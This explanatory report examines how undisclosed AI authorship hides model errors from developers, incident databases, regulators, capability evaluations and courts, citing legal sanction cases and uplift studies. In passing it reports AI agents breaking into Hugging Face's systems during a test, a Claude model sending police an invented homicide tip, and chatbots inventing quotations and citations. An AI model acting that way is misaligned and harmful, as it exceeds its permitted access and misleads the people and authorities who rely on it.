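Some of the newspaper articles that models wrote without disclosure must contain the models' mistakes, and the newspapers probably attributed any mistakes they noticed to the reporter. Correcting the article helps its readers, but the model's developer never hears about the error, and the model can make it again for someone else.

### One false quotation, step by step

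The quotation that Ars Technica wrongly attributed to Scott Shambaugh is unusually easy to trace because the reporter, Benj Edwards, explained that it came from ChatGPT. He had turned to ChatGPT when a tool built on Claude Code failed. The table shows what people would have lost at each step if he had said nothing or had admitted only to using "AI".

| Step | If nobody mentions AI | If people know only that it was "AI" |
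|---|---|---|
| A model produces the quotation | Nobody knows there is a conversation worth saving | Any of several companies might hold the conversation |
| The reporter and editor review it | The editor has no special reason to compare it with the blog | The editor knows to compare it, whichever model it was |
| The site publishes it | Readers assume Shambaugh said it | Readers can be wary, but can't look up the tool's known faults |
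| Someone discovers it | Shambaugh would probably think the reporter made it up | He can guess at the cause but not test his guess |
| The site corrects it | It fixes one article and may check the reporter's others | It can check other AI-assisted articles, but can't pick out those that used the same tool |
| Someone reports the incident | No AI incident database would include it | Nobody can group it with other errors by the same model |
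| The developer changes the model | No developer knows of a fault | Each developer can assume the fault was another company's |

Knowing that some model was involved is mostly enough to correct an error. The product's name matters later, when someone wants to prevent the same error from affecting other people.

Even Edwards's explanation would leave a developer unsure whether ChatGPT paraphrased Shambaugh's blog, as Edwards thought, or made the words up because it couldn't open the page, as Shambaugh suspects. These are different faults, because ChatGPT should have quoted exactly or made clear that it was paraphrasing if it had the text, and should have told Edwards that the page wouldn't load if it didn't. The ChatGPT conversation would probably show which happened. A complaint about "the AI tool" could also easily have gone to Anthropic, whose product had failed but, as far as Edwards's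 account goes, hadn't made anything up.

### What a developer needs to know

A developer investigating an error will usually try to reproduce it. This is difficult because models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a false answer once and a true one the next time. A useful report would contain six things:

1. The model and its version. "ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times.
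2. The prompt, with the earlier conversation and any files the user supplied.
3. The settings, such as whether web search was on and whether the user had given standing instructions.
4. The tools the model used and what they returned, such as a page's text or an error message.
5. The exact output, before anyone changed it.
6. Any later edits. If the reporter added the quotation marks, part of the mistake is the reporter's.

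Public cases rarely provide more than the first item, and they usually lack the version. Charlotin's database of court decisions has a column for the AI tool. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and tallied that column for American cases involving lawyers. The other two rows of the table are hand counts of consecutive entries on saved copies of Charlotin's page, and they cover all countries and all kinds of party.

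| Entries | Product named | "Unidentified" | "Implied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 587 American entries involving lawyers, to October 2026 | 117 | 145 | 321 |
| 50 entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026 | 3 | 3 | 44 |
| 50 entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025 | 4 | 8 | 38 |

"Implied" seems to mean that AI use was inferred from the false citations, and "Unidentified" that AI was clearly used but it was unclear which product. In *Grimmer v. Citibank*, for example, the claimant admitted relying on an AI drafting tool, which Charlotin lists as unidentified.

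By Vaquill's count, Charlotin could name a product in 20% of the entries and recorded AI use only as implied in 55%. In the two smaller samples, he named a product in 7 of 100 entries and in 2 of the 31 that involved American lawyers. Only one of those seven entries includes a model version, ChatGPT-4o.

Of the 117 Vaquill entries that name a product, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, 6 Copilot and 5 Gemini. Between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Ranking the products by these figures would be a mistake, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one, and the four-fifths of all entries that name no product could change the order.

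The name of a tool can also be misleading. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the listed tool is Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, because the court accepted that a lawyer's reliance on it explained a nonexistent citation. It is unclear from Charlotin's summary whether an AI feature produced the citation or the service had a bad record.

*United States v. Czartorski* is probably the most informative of the hundred entries. The lawyer told the court that he had found the relevant cases himself and then "entered the cases into ChatGPT" to have it highlight favourable arguments. His filing contained three invented cases and misrepresented two others. If his account is right, ChatGPT added cases to a list it had only been asked to analyse, which is a much more specific fault than "ChatGPT hallucinated". OpenAI could test for this by giving ChatGPT lists of real cases and counting the ones it adds,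 though it would still have to guess the version and the exact prompt.

Courts have little reason to find out more, as *Fletcher* showed, because a lawyer has to check citations whatever produced them.

### How incident databases collect cases

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the best known, which draws on news coverage. Its entry on Margaux Blanchard, the invented freelancer whose articles Wired and Business Insider removed, is titled *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* and groups 21 press articles published between 21 August and 1 September 2025. The entry has a short summary and an explanation of why the case counts as an incident, both labelled as AI-generated. Each article has its own classification.

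The entry cites 21 reports as evidence, but three are the same Guardian story, published on the Guardian's site, Yahoo and AOL. The list omits Press Gazette's investigation, which had prompted most of the removals. Nobody had established which model wrote the articles, and the entry contains only a guess that it was "likely a large language model like ChatGPT".

The classifications depend on how each journalist told the story. Twenty of the articles count as reports of an AI incident. The remaining article, from MediaPost, covers the same removals but counts only as background information, on the grounds that it "does not report any direct or indirect harm".

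A press-based database can include an error only if a journalist writes about it and connects it with AI. If a newspaper's correction reads "An earlier version of this article misquoted the senator", the database has nothing to collect, even if a chatbot invented the quotation. Similarly, Charlotin can list a decision only if the court discusses AI use. Both methods therefore favour strange or embarrassing errors, such as a fake journalist or a citation to a case that never existed. A wrong date or a slightly overstated finding looks like ordinary carelessness, so these databases probably miss nearly all such errors. A developer or regulator who finds few reports about a model should not conclude that it makes few mistakes.

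### What companies must report

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers (the companies that put an AI system on the market) must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI covered by existing product legislation. Article 73 probably has little practical effect until those obligations apply.

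The second duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must already "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

An ordinary fronted error would almost never qualify. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of four results:

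- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A false quotation or an invented reference does none of these. Such an error is most likely to lead to the third result, for example if a judge used AI to research the law and decided someone's rights based on a case that didn't exist. The Act's high-risk list covers systems intended to help judges research the law, but not those that lawyers use to write briefs.

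Even a grave error might go unreported, because the provider must first know about it. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Article 73 deadlines start once the provider is aware of a possible serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. Someone who hides a model's role keeps the provider from seeing that link. If a patient died after following a medical leaflet that a model wrote and a person claimed as their own, the model's developer would probably hear, if it heard anything, that the author had been careless. The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to inform the provider of serious incidents, but one that is concealing its use of a model is unlikely to do so.

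Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of this fine gives a company a strong reason to report what it knows, but not to look for more.

Few other places had any such duty until recently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. The act concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so an invented quotation would fall far below its reporting threshold.

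Some far more serious events are also hard to fit into these laws. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible for the break-in, which happened during an internal test. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger requirements to share information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

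The law reasonably concentrates on events like that. If companies had to report every false quotation, the AI Office would receive an enormous number of reports, most of them trivial. But this leaves the reporting of ordinary errors voluntary, and it depends on people being willing to admit they used the model.

### What a provider can see

Model providers hold records that editors never see. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about Russian and Iranian accounts it had banned. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, had published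 or republished them between July 2025 and October 2026.

Each editor dealt with a fluent writer offering a polished article. OpenAI could see that the operators behind the seven names mostly wrote their prompts in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They also had ChatGPT draft their pitches to editors and their internal reports. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write prose that legitimate outlets would publish.

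The case shows that account records can expose a coordinated deception, but they are less useful for tracing a mistake. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT both to improve the articles and to offer them to editors, so the records indicated that the articles were meant for publication. If a reporter copies one quotation from a chatbot into a draft, the records don't show where it went. Someone has to tell the provider about the article or the newspaper about the conversation before the two can be connected. The campaign's main deception was also about who wrote the articles. OpenAI said ChatGPT was used to refine them, and the published accounts don't identify any hallucinations in them.

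CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, wants AI companies to publish such reports routinely because they can see activity that social media platforms and governments may not. That would help editors, but it requires the companies to look at what their users write. An Iranian dissident who publishes in English under a pen name might also write prompts in Persian, use a VPN and have ChatGPT polish the result. The seven names and the internal reports set the campaign apart, and OpenAI could learn of those only from the content of the accounts.

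Scrutiny of that kind is easier to justify for a covert political campaign than for careless quotations. To find careless quotations, a provider would have to search the conversations of huge numbers of honest users, including lawyers' confidential drafts and reporters' notes about their sources. It would be better for the writer who made the mistake to send the provider the conversation. When a writer admits what happened, the editor should therefore ask them to save the conversation straight away.

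OpenAI also chooses what to publish. It didn't name the outlets, so readers depended on journalists to find them. NPR identified Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos, where the posts appeared in a section that staff don't review. It cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor by four of the invented authors. When OpenAI reported an earlier Iranian campaign, bne IntelliNews wrote in *OpenAI claims it banned "Iranian influence operations" using its tech* that it could not find the social media posts OpenAI described. It also complained that OpenAI hadn't released the IP addresses that would show the campaign came from Iran.

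The October report is restrained in places. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not identify who was behind the Iranian campaign, though it looked like an operation for hire.

The more important bias is probably in what OpenAI chooses to report on. It has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and each report shows the company catching people who misused its product. A report on quotations that ChatGPT invented for honest customers would show the product failing, so OpenAI has much less reason to write one.

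### Whether testing would find the same errors

Developers largely don't need users to admit to using AI to find errors that come from the model alone, because they can test for them. A developer can ask a model for thousands of references or birthdays, count the false ones and train the next version to make fewer, all without seeing any lawyer's chat log. Charlotin thinks better models and tools explain the recent fall in court cases, which supports this point, since the models improved even though most of his entries don't identify the model used.

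Tests are worse at catching errors that depend on circumstances nobody thought to include. Edwards went to ChatGPT after another tool had failed, with material from a blog that blocks AI programs. Matina Stevis-Gridneff of The New York Times got a summary formatted like a transcript. Developers can easily write a test for either situation, but only after somebody tells them about it.

Testing a model by itself also can't show which of its errors people will overlook. Suppose a new version invents half as many quotations, but each one is twice as likely to get past an editor. The developer would record a large improvement, but just as many false quotations would end up in print. To notice this, the developer would need cases from real use, including what the writer and editor checked.

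Even in their own tests, developers do not always notice errors quickly. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic knew that it was running a test and which model was in it, but when a stranger publishes a model's false statement under their own name, the developer does not know that a model wrote it or which one.

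## Correcting capability estimates for hidden AI use

People who hide their use of AI can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. If participants secretly use the model in an experiment meant to measure unaided humans, its advantage over people seems smaller. The model seems more reliable if people fix its mistakes before publishing its work. Companies and governments rely partly on capability estimates when they decide whether a model is safe to release, and correcting those estimates requires knowing roughly how much AI use went unreported.

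### Human baselines that include a model's answers

Suppose unaided people score 60 on a test and a model scores 80. If 40% of the supposedly human answers come from the model, the human baseline is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80, or 68, and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 12. If *q* is the share of answers that come from the model:

measured gap = (1 − q) × true gap

The formula also applies when the model scores lower than people. If people score 80 on their own and the model scores 60, hidden use lowers the human baseline to 72, so the model appears to trail by 12 points instead of 20. Hidden use therefore makes the gap between the model and people look smaller, whichever scores higher.

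In 2023, researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to summarise abstracts. They tracked the workers' keystrokes and ran the summaries through a program trained to recognise AI text. *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production* estimates that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. If the same share of answers came from the model in the example above, a measured lead of 12 points would mean a true lead of about 18 to 22. But language models are well suited to summarising, and the researchers said it was unclear whether the finding applied to other tasks.

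Models can now also do many of the simple "real-effort" tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid, that economists often use to measure how hard people work for pay. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight standard tasks to 23 models, 20 times each. They sent each model the instructions and an image of the task, as a participant could with a screenshot. Every model cost a small fraction of what a person would typically earn for the same work.

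| Task | Average of 23 models | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Decoding letters from a table | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Completing a number sequence | 90.0% | 90% | 95% |
| Reading distorted text | 77.4% | 80% | 85% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% | 20% | 75% |
| Counting zeros in a grid | 27.2% | 0% | 85% |
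| Solving a small Sudoku | 25.0% | 0% | 20% |

A participant who secretly gave the zero-counting task to Gemini 3.1 Pro would usually have been right, while one who used GPT-5 would have been wrong every time. The formula for the gap assumes that participants used the model being tested, so it can mislead even a researcher who knows exactly how many of them used AI. The low scores may also be partly due to the experiment's time and token limits. Belotti and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it took more than two minutes or 2,048 tokens (word fragments), including the model's reasoning, but a participant could allow the model more time and tokens.

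The experiment shows that outsourcing these tasks is easy and profitable, but not how often people do it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns that the practice may spread, because AI agents that can navigate websites on their own could let people with no technical skill produce convincing survey responses.

Published baselines often give too little information to rule out hidden AI use. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare people and models reliably. Contamination is plausible in baselines collected online without supervision, but its extent is unknown unless someone monitored the participants.

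Hidden AI use can also affect the data that developers pay people to write for training and testing models. If a contractor has a model write a test's answer key and 10% of the key is wrong, a model that gives the same answers will score 100%, while one that answers everything correctly will score 90%. The Mechanical Turk study is good evidence that some paid workers hand in a model's work, but it covers only one research task. AI companies may screen and supervise their contractors more closely, so the 33% to 46% estimate shouldn't be applied to them.

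### Control groups that use AI

An uplift study compares people who have AI help with a control group who should have none. Suppose AI would raise anyone's score by 20 points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it to full effect. The control group's average rises by 5 points, so the study finds an effect of only 15. If *c* is the share of the control group that gets the full benefit:

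measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

Correcting for hidden AI use matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where an underestimate can make a model look safer than it is. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials on acquiring bioweapons contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

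A modest amount of cheating could change such a decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In one of its sample reports, for an imaginary model, an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices counts towards a higher risk rating. If the true uplift were 36 points and a fifth of the control group used AI to full effect, the measured uplift would be 28.8 points, below the threshold.

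One of the 16 researchers interviewed by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* said that keeping a control group away from AI is harder than keeping patients away from an experimental drug. The researcher expected cheating to be a particular problem when the control group can use the internet. McCaslin and colleagues point out that participants can use commercial AI tools "after hours", and that search engines now show people AI-generated answers they didn't ask for.

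Someone trying to build a weapon would be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest performance bonuses to make participants try equally hard. But bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour, without bonuses, and argue that these participants had little or no incentive to cheat. That is reasonable, although some may have used a chatbot to save effort, and people paid regardless of their score may try less hard than a real attacker.

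In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 people with little biology experience worked on difficult computer-based tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study's platform recorded every use of the models it hosted, but Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule out that participants used other models elsewhere. This ratio is very sensitive to hidden use. If 4.16 is a simple ratio of average scores, and 10% of the control group had the full benefit of AI, the true ratio would be about 6.4.

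A laboratory trial with much stricter controls found less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Everyone used laptops and phones supplied by the study, and firewalls blocked the control group from using chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging apps. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group still admitted occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

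Those four admissions put a rough limit on the known bias. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference of 13.5 points. Even if all four had received the full benefit of AI, the true effect would be about 14.3 points. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but 20% of the control group would have had to use it to raise the estimate to 17 points.

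Hidden use is also a poor explanation for the trial's main result, which was that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks. On average, contamination shrinks a benefit but doesn't reverse it. A more likely problem is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

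If researchers know who used AI, they can adjust for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking use with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. The main analysis should still compare participants by assigned group. Removing control participants who used AI can introduce a new bias, because they may have found the task hardest, and without them the control group would look more capable than it was.

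A second analysis can then estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment. The usual method divides the difference in scores between the groups by the difference in their rates of AI use. If 90% of the AI group and 15% of the control group used AI, a measured effect of 15 points becomes 15 / (0.90 − 0.15) = 20 points. This also corrects for people who were offered AI and ignored it. Some of Hong and colleagues' AI group, for example, barely used the models.

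McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting how researchers tried to prevent contamination and any notable cases of it. This advice is preliminary and appears in an appendix, separate from the standard's 28 criteria, which cover benchmark tests, so a company could meet all 28 without reporting anything about its control group. Outsiders also can't check studies that stay private. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

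If the question is what a new model adds to existing tools, a control group without AI is arguably the wrong comparison, because most people, including would-be attackers, already have chatbots. Researchers should then give the whole control group the same older model, because a few people secretly using unknown tools don't provide a clear comparison. But comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a large total increase behind a series of small ones, which an interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

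### Selection in published work

Most people form their view of AI from the work they see, not from uplift studies. If the people who publish that work don't mention the model, the model's successes look like their own. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post about measuring people and AI together, describes how Paul Biggar, who has a PhD in compiler design, built a compiler with Claude Code in one to two weeks. He said it would have taken at least two years without AI. If he hadn't mentioned Claude, other programmers would have seen only a very fast engineer. However, the two years are his own estimate, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that developers' reports of very large time savings can be quite unreliable.

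Dartmouth's provost, Santiago Schnell, at first told the journal nothing about Claude's work on his chemistry paper. He later wrote to acknowledge ChatGPT's help but still left Claude out. Anyone using the paper or the letter to judge which models help with research would have missed Claude's contribution.

Misplaced credit probably does little harm to developers' own estimates, since they can test their models directly. It is a bigger problem for people who depend on the public record, such as a research funder estimating how much AI contributes to chemistry. A funder who thinks a few researchers have become unusually productive may pay for more researchers when it should have paid for access to a model.

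Unreported corrections make a model look more reliable than it is, because they hide its failures. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and the people using it catch and correct 90% of the errors before publishing. Readers then find mistakes in only 2% of the answers. If a manager sees that 2% and stops having people check the model's work, 20% of the published answers will be wrong.

The published error rate can't reveal the original one unless the share of errors caught is also known:

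original error rate = published error rate / (1 − share caught)

A published error rate of 2% could mean that the model's first draft had an error rate of 4%, if people caught half the errors, or 40%, if they caught 95%. Only the people who checked the draft could report the share they caught, and to do so they would have to admit that a model wrote it.

Zhao and colleagues provide one of the few available figures, estimating that 85.3% of the invented references in biology preprints remained in the journal versions. Journal publication therefore does little to make models look more reliable on this error. The number of invented references that authors removed before posting the preprints is still unknown.

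Some public records make models look worse than they are. Charlotin's database of court cases, for example, leaves out accurate briefs that lawyers drafted with ChatGPT and checked. If people take credit for a model's successes and blame it for its failures, the record will contain mostly failures. We can't assume this offsets the opposite bias, where models look better because people quietly fix their errors, since the two biases affect different records and nobody knows the size of either.

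### What the remedies cost

Supervised testing is the most reliable way to keep AI out of a baseline or control group, but it is expensive. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours, on top of laboratory and staff costs. Tight control can also make a study less realistic. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that longer studies in ordinary workplaces show how people really use AI but give the control group more chances to access it.

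Recording participants' work costs less. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study, with five participants and 20 papers, of whether AI agents help people reproduce published computations. The researchers published detailed logs of each participant's terminal (the window where they typed commands) from sessions with and without AI. Outsiders can check the sessions meant to be AI-free for signs of AI use. However, a terminal log won't show a chatbot open on a phone, and full screen recording is more intrusive and takes longer to review.

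The easiest way to find hidden AI use is to ask participants about it. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. This only works if admitting it doesn't affect their pay, and the number who admit it is a minimum because some will still say nothing. An amnesty would make sense in almost every study, including supervised ones, since four people in Hong and colleagues' control group reported using AI despite the firewalls.

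A strict ban can create its own bias if people no longer want to work without AI. In August 2025, METR began an experiment with 57 software developers, who submitted tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

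The missing tasks were probably those where AI would have helped most, so the study likely underestimates AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers from METR's previous study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or assigning everyone fixed tasks, though fixed tasks would be less realistic than letting developers work on their own projects.

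*Cyborg evals* argues that even engineers who honestly work without AI no longer provide a good baseline, because they have grown used to having it. It gives the example of a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and takes them 20 hours now, but cites no source for those figures. If engineers have slowed down that much without AI, a model that can do the task would look more capable than it would have against the 2024 baseline. Secret AI use would have the opposite effect, because the engineers would finish sooner and the task would look easier.

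The post proposes comparing people using the current model with people using the next one, instead of trying to find people who use no AI. Participants would then have no reason to hide their AI use. But the comparison shows only what the new model adds, so it can't replace an unaided baseline for estimating how much AI helps a novice in total.

Researchers learn more by reporting scores separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for novices alone, novices with AI, models alone and experts without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A single score for "humans with AI" would have hidden this difference and underestimated what the models could do. The drawback is that researchers have to recruit and test several groups, and still have to monitor the two without AI for hidden use.

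Researchers who can't afford supervision can at least publish a range of estimates. If a study finds an effect of 15 points, the true effect would be about 16 if 5% of the control group had the full benefit of AI, 19 if 20% did, and 25 if 40% did. A regulator could then see how much secret AI use would push the estimate over a safety threshold, and ask for a supervised study if that amount seems realistic.

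## Deciding who is liable

A court hearing a claim about AI-written work that a person presented as their own has to decide who pays. The possible defendants range from the person who signed the work to the company that built the model, and the rules differ between countries. Most of the decided cases are American and involve lawyers, so they are a better guide to liability for court filings than for newspaper articles or consultants' reports.

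### The person who signed

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the legal basis for holding lawyers liable for filings in US federal courts. Before filing a document, lawyers must make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" into the facts and the law, as the US District Court for the District of Delaware restated in a 2026 case about AI errors. To penalise a lawyer, a judge must find that the lawyer signed a document containing an error that a reasonable check would have caught, but does not need proof that a model wrote the document.

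Outside the courts, claimants usually rely on contract or negligence. A contract claim requires a promise about the work, such as a novelist's warranty that the text is original, and a breach of that promise. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, carelessness, and a loss caused by the carelessness. The duty is often the obstacle, because when a false statement costs someone only money, courts generally look for a closer relationship than a columnist has with readers, such as an adviser's with a client. An investor who trades on a false figure in a fronted column probably can't recover the loss, however careless the columnist was.

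Concealing AI authorship mostly makes the person who signs the work easier to sue, because someone who claims to have written it has nobody else to blame. It helps less with a fraud claim, because the claimant must show that the signer knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and a signer who trusted a chatbot can say they believed it. The lie about authorship supports a claim only if it led to the loss, for example by persuading the claimant to pay for the work.

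### Co-signers and supervisors

Under Rule 11, each signer is responsible for their own signature, even if a colleague wrote the document. Courts do consider each person's role when they set the penalty. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware had found that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer from the area who joins a case led by lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

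Receiving the brief late is the weaker of his two points. Local counsel can refuse to sign, and looking up a few citations doesn't take long. If courts routinely accepted lateness as an excuse, lead lawyers could protect their colleagues by sending every draft an hour before the deadline. Taking responsibility is a better reason for leniency, but it doesn't always work. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the lawyer who took responsibility in a Kansas patent case received the heaviest penalty. Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) reports that all four lawyers had breached Rule 11 by signing.

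According to an opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, local counsel had sworn to remain responsible for the lead lawyer's filings, and both lawyers signed the memorandum. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the judge penalised both over at least eight invented citations.

| Federal court | Lawyers at fault | How the judge divided the penalties |
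|---|---|---|
| Delaware, reported November 2026 | 3 | $3,000 sanctions against two; nothing for local counsel |
| Kansas, February 2026 | 4 | $5,000, loss of admission to the court and a disciplinary referral for the lawyer who took responsibility; $3,000 each for two others; the remaining $1,000 for the fourth |
| Pennsylvania, January 2026 | 2 | $4,000 to a legal charity from one; the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group |

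A supervisor who didn't sign can still be liable for failing to supervise. The claimant must show that the supervisor was in charge of the work and didn't take reasonable steps to have it checked.

When someone hides their use of a model from their team, blame is harder to divide because a co-signer can say they were never told. As with arXiv's co-authors, that excuse is convincing only for errors the co-signer couldn't have spotted. A record of who checked which parts, made at the time, would be much better evidence than what the signers say about each other afterwards.

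### The employer

Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant has to prove the employee's fault and its connection with the job. Hiding AI use from the employer doesn't usually defeat this kind of claim, but it may defeat a separate claim that the employer was careless, since a firm can't easily supervise the use of a tool it doesn't know about.

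Judges have more freedom when they decide whether to punish a firm. In January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court, filed a brief with fabricated quotations, which the defendants exposed five days later. According to LexBlog's *Chancery addresses AI hallucinations in court filings* (2026), the judge cited a rule that makes law firms jointly responsible for violations by their partners, associates and employees. The lawyer and his firm had to explain under oath how they had used AI and what written policies the firm had at the time.

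The lawyer had to pay $2,500 and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, paid nothing, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. This may have helped the firm, but the policy didn't prevent the error. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and his first correction only removed the quotation marks, leaving the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

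Firms are at greater risk when the response to an error makes matters worse. Mealey's *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Colorado sanctioned a lawyer and her firm $3,000 for her conduct after she learned that citations might be fake. Public employers can also face questions about shared responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* reports that a magistrate judge asked why an entire US attorney's office shouldn't be jointly responsible after a federal prosecutor blamed fabricated quotations on accidentally filing an unfinished draft.

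### The publisher or client

A publisher that prints a defamatory statement is generally liable for it alongside the writer. In the United States, the person defamed must also prove that the publisher was at fault. A private individual usually has to show carelessness, but a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. If a contributor hides a model's role, the publisher can argue in its defence that it had no reason for doubt. That defence weakens once a reader complains or an editor notices an invented source. It also gives publishers a reason not to ask about AI, unless courts come to treat asking as part of ordinary care.

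Clients can also be harmed by work done in their name. In an Oregon case, a federal court found evidence that one of the plaintiffs had helped generate fake citations. It permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined the lead lawyer, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). More often, the client has a claim and can rely on its contract.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties. CFO Dive puts the contract at about A$440,000. Three days before Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025, department staff emailed the firm a list of formatting faults in the footnotes, including three links that led to "page not found". The emails are in the department's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025).

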